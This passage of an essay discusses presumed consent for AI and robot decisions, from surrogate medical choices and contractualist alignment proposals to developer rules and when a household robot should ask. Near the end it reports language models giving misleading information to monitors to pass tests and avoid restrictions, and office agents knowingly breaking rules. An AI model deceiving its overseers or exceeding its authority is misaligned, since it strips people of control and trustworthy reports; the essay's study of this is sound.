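An apparent consensus can also be limited to certain places. Surgeons operated on 94% to 98% of patients with broken hips in several large American and British samples, but in a study from Singapore, 26% of patients chose not to have surgery. A machine trained on data from one place could easily mistake local habit for what everyone wants.

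### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared predictions by relatives and other representatives with patients' own answers to hypothetical questions. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

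This leaves plenty of room for a machine to predict patients' wishes better than relatives do. Some bioethicists have proposed statistical models that base the prediction on what similar people want. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on the individual patient's own writing and other records of their life. Supporters hope this will improve predictions and reduce distress for relatives, many of whom find these decisions very hard.

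Critics worry that a model might get the right answer for reasons the patient wouldn't recognise, or exclude relatives from a decision they should share. A model can also be accurate overall while making all its errors about one group of patients. If 80% of patients wanted a treatment, a model that always predicted "yes" would beat the relatives' 68% accuracy, but it would be wrong about every patient who didn't want the treatment, and those are the patients for whom consent matters most.

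These models are an alternative to asking relatives, who are often guessing too. Even a model more accurate than every relative wouldn't justify overriding a patient who could speak. But patients could authorise a model in advance, as they can appoint a relative. Using its prediction would then have the patient's permission, because the patient would have chosen this way of making the decision.

A household robot could work in the same way. If the owner tells it to throw out anything it is sure they don't want, it has standing permission, and its knowledge of the owner helps it work out what that permission covers. Without that permission, the same knowledge would give it much less right to act.

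### What everyone would agree to

The jar has one owner, but many actions affect several people whose interests conflict. According to contractualism, we should act on the terms those people would agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose this as an ideal for AI systems. They accept that nobody can gather everyone before each decision, so they propose that a system choose among less demanding ways to approximate the agreement. It could arrange a real negotiation, simulate one, imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule based on earlier agreements.

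One version of the proposal has the system choose the method $m$ that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right].$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method produces, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains compared with not cooperating, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains protects individuals better than adding them. If one arrangement gives Alice 10 and Bob nothing, and another gives them 5 each, both sums are 10, but the products are 0 and 25. As in the jar calculation, which involved fewer people, a higher-cost method is worthwhile when the information it provides raises the expected product by more than the extra cost.

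Levine and colleagues tested the idea on cases where following a rule would mean giving up a benefit. In one set, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the easy cases, Hank would get less than $20 for serious damage, such as breaking all the windows. In the hard cases, he would get more than $1 million for something minor, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. Another 240 cases involved AI agents, such as one deciding whether to open a colleague's protected file when it couldn't contact the colleague.

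All four models were nearly perfect on the easy cases about AI agents. When told to follow simple rules, they often got the hard cases wrong. When told to simulate a negotiation, they got nearly all the hard cases right but wrote much more. Models that first chose a method, based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, fell in between on both effort and accuracy.

These scores show that models can follow the method, not that the method is right. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers by asking which action would benefit everyone, and in every hard case that action was breaking the rule. Someone who thinks the colleague's permission matters for its own sake would mark the same answers differently.

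The proposal seems most useful for interpreting rules. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party to which all the affected neighbours have agreed. A system that interpreted the ban according to its purpose would let the party go on. Hank's neighbour, however, hasn't agreed to anything, and if Hank can knock on the door, he has no good reason to simulate the conversation. If the neighbour is on a plane and the offer is about to expire, the simulation may be a better guide than the rule.

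### When there is no time to ask

Chai and Railton point out that driverless cars have to make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, without time to consult a human. No form of consent is quick enough for these decisions. Enoch describes a similar case, based on one from John Stuart Mill, in which someone who doesn't share your language is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. You may be justified in holding them back, but the justification is much weaker once an interpreter has explained the danger.

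A self-driving car's passengers have agreed to be driven, but the pedestrians around it haven't agreed to anything, and the car can't ask them. People can, however, discuss in advance how cars should generally behave in emergencies. Chai and Railton compare this to medicine and public safety, where societies have developed standards through broad deliberation without letting a few companies or governments dominate. Such standards give the public some control over what the car does, although individual pedestrians still haven't given permission.

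A machine can also run out of time because it planned poorly. If a robot puts off its question until the rubbish lorry is outside, the emergency doesn't entitle it to guess, because a well-designed robot would have noticed earlier that it would need an answer.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes an approach close to the value-of-asking calculation. Anthropic accepts that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and wants Claude to look for ways to lose less of it, such as sending a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay, and to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or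 would prohibit if asked.

That last rule uses a prediction to restrain Claude, which is safer than using one to justify its actions. Claude may ask an unnecessary question if it wrongly predicts a refusal, but it may destroy something irreplaceable if it wrongly predicts approval.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, puts more weight on agreeing limits beforehand. The September 2025 version requires a model that works autonomously to stay within an agreed scope that sets out which subgoals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to check. This is closer to standing permission and gives users more control over what they have authorised, but nobody can list every case in advance, so the model will still need judgement about those the agreement doesn't mention.

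Models don't always follow such rules. Chai and Railton note that some language models have responded to monitoring with misleading information that helped them appear to pass tests and avoid restrictions.

An agent may exceed its authority because it misjudges what people would allow, or because it knows the limit and ignores it. In Li, Fung and colleagues' office tasks, models that broke the rules later judged most of their own violations unethical, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. Better predictions of what people would allow wouldn't stop an agent from ignoring a limit it already knows.

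Tests of how agents behave can also conflict. An agent that opened its colleague's protected file would get full marks from Levine and colleagues for seeing that everyone would benefit, but it would fail a test of whether agents stay within their authority. Developers have to decide which behaviour they want before they can train or measure it.

### When a robot should ask

A robot has more reason to ask when it couldn't undo a mistake. Pierscionek (2008), in *What is presumed when we presume consent?*, argues that a presumption is provisional, so anyone who acts on one should leave room to reverse the action. A surgeon can't reverse the removal of an organ, but a robot can put a jar of jam in a box for the owner to check instead of throwing it out. Suppose that using the box is worth 9 if the jar is rubbish and −1 if it is a keepsake. If the jar is 90% likely to be rubbish, using the box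 is worth 8, compared with 3 for throwing the jar out and 9 for asking, before subtracting anything for the interruption. A robot that can find a reversible option often doesn't need to interrupt anyone.

High stakes also favour asking, partly because the robot has to estimate them. The −60 for losing a keepsake was a guess about what the owner cares about, and people's choices are often a poor guide to that. A robot that is 99% sure of the odds may be much less sure of the harm. If it underestimates the harm, it also underestimates the value of asking.

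Presumed permission is less reliable when people disagree about what they want. Almost everyone wants doctors to restart their heart, and almost nobody wants to keep an empty juice bottle, but people differ a great deal over old letters, medical risks and what to do with a dead parent's belongings. If two sisters share the kitchen, one may treasure the jar while the other wants it gone, and averaging their answers wouldn't give the robot permission from both.

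Rights, by contrast, give the robot a reason to ask even when it is certain of the answer. It doesn't have to ask about every object, because owners can give permission in advance and limit it as they like. The owner could tell the robot to throw out any expired food with a printed label and to leave anything with a handwritten label. The robot could then clear most of the cupboard without asking again, and it would leave the jam.
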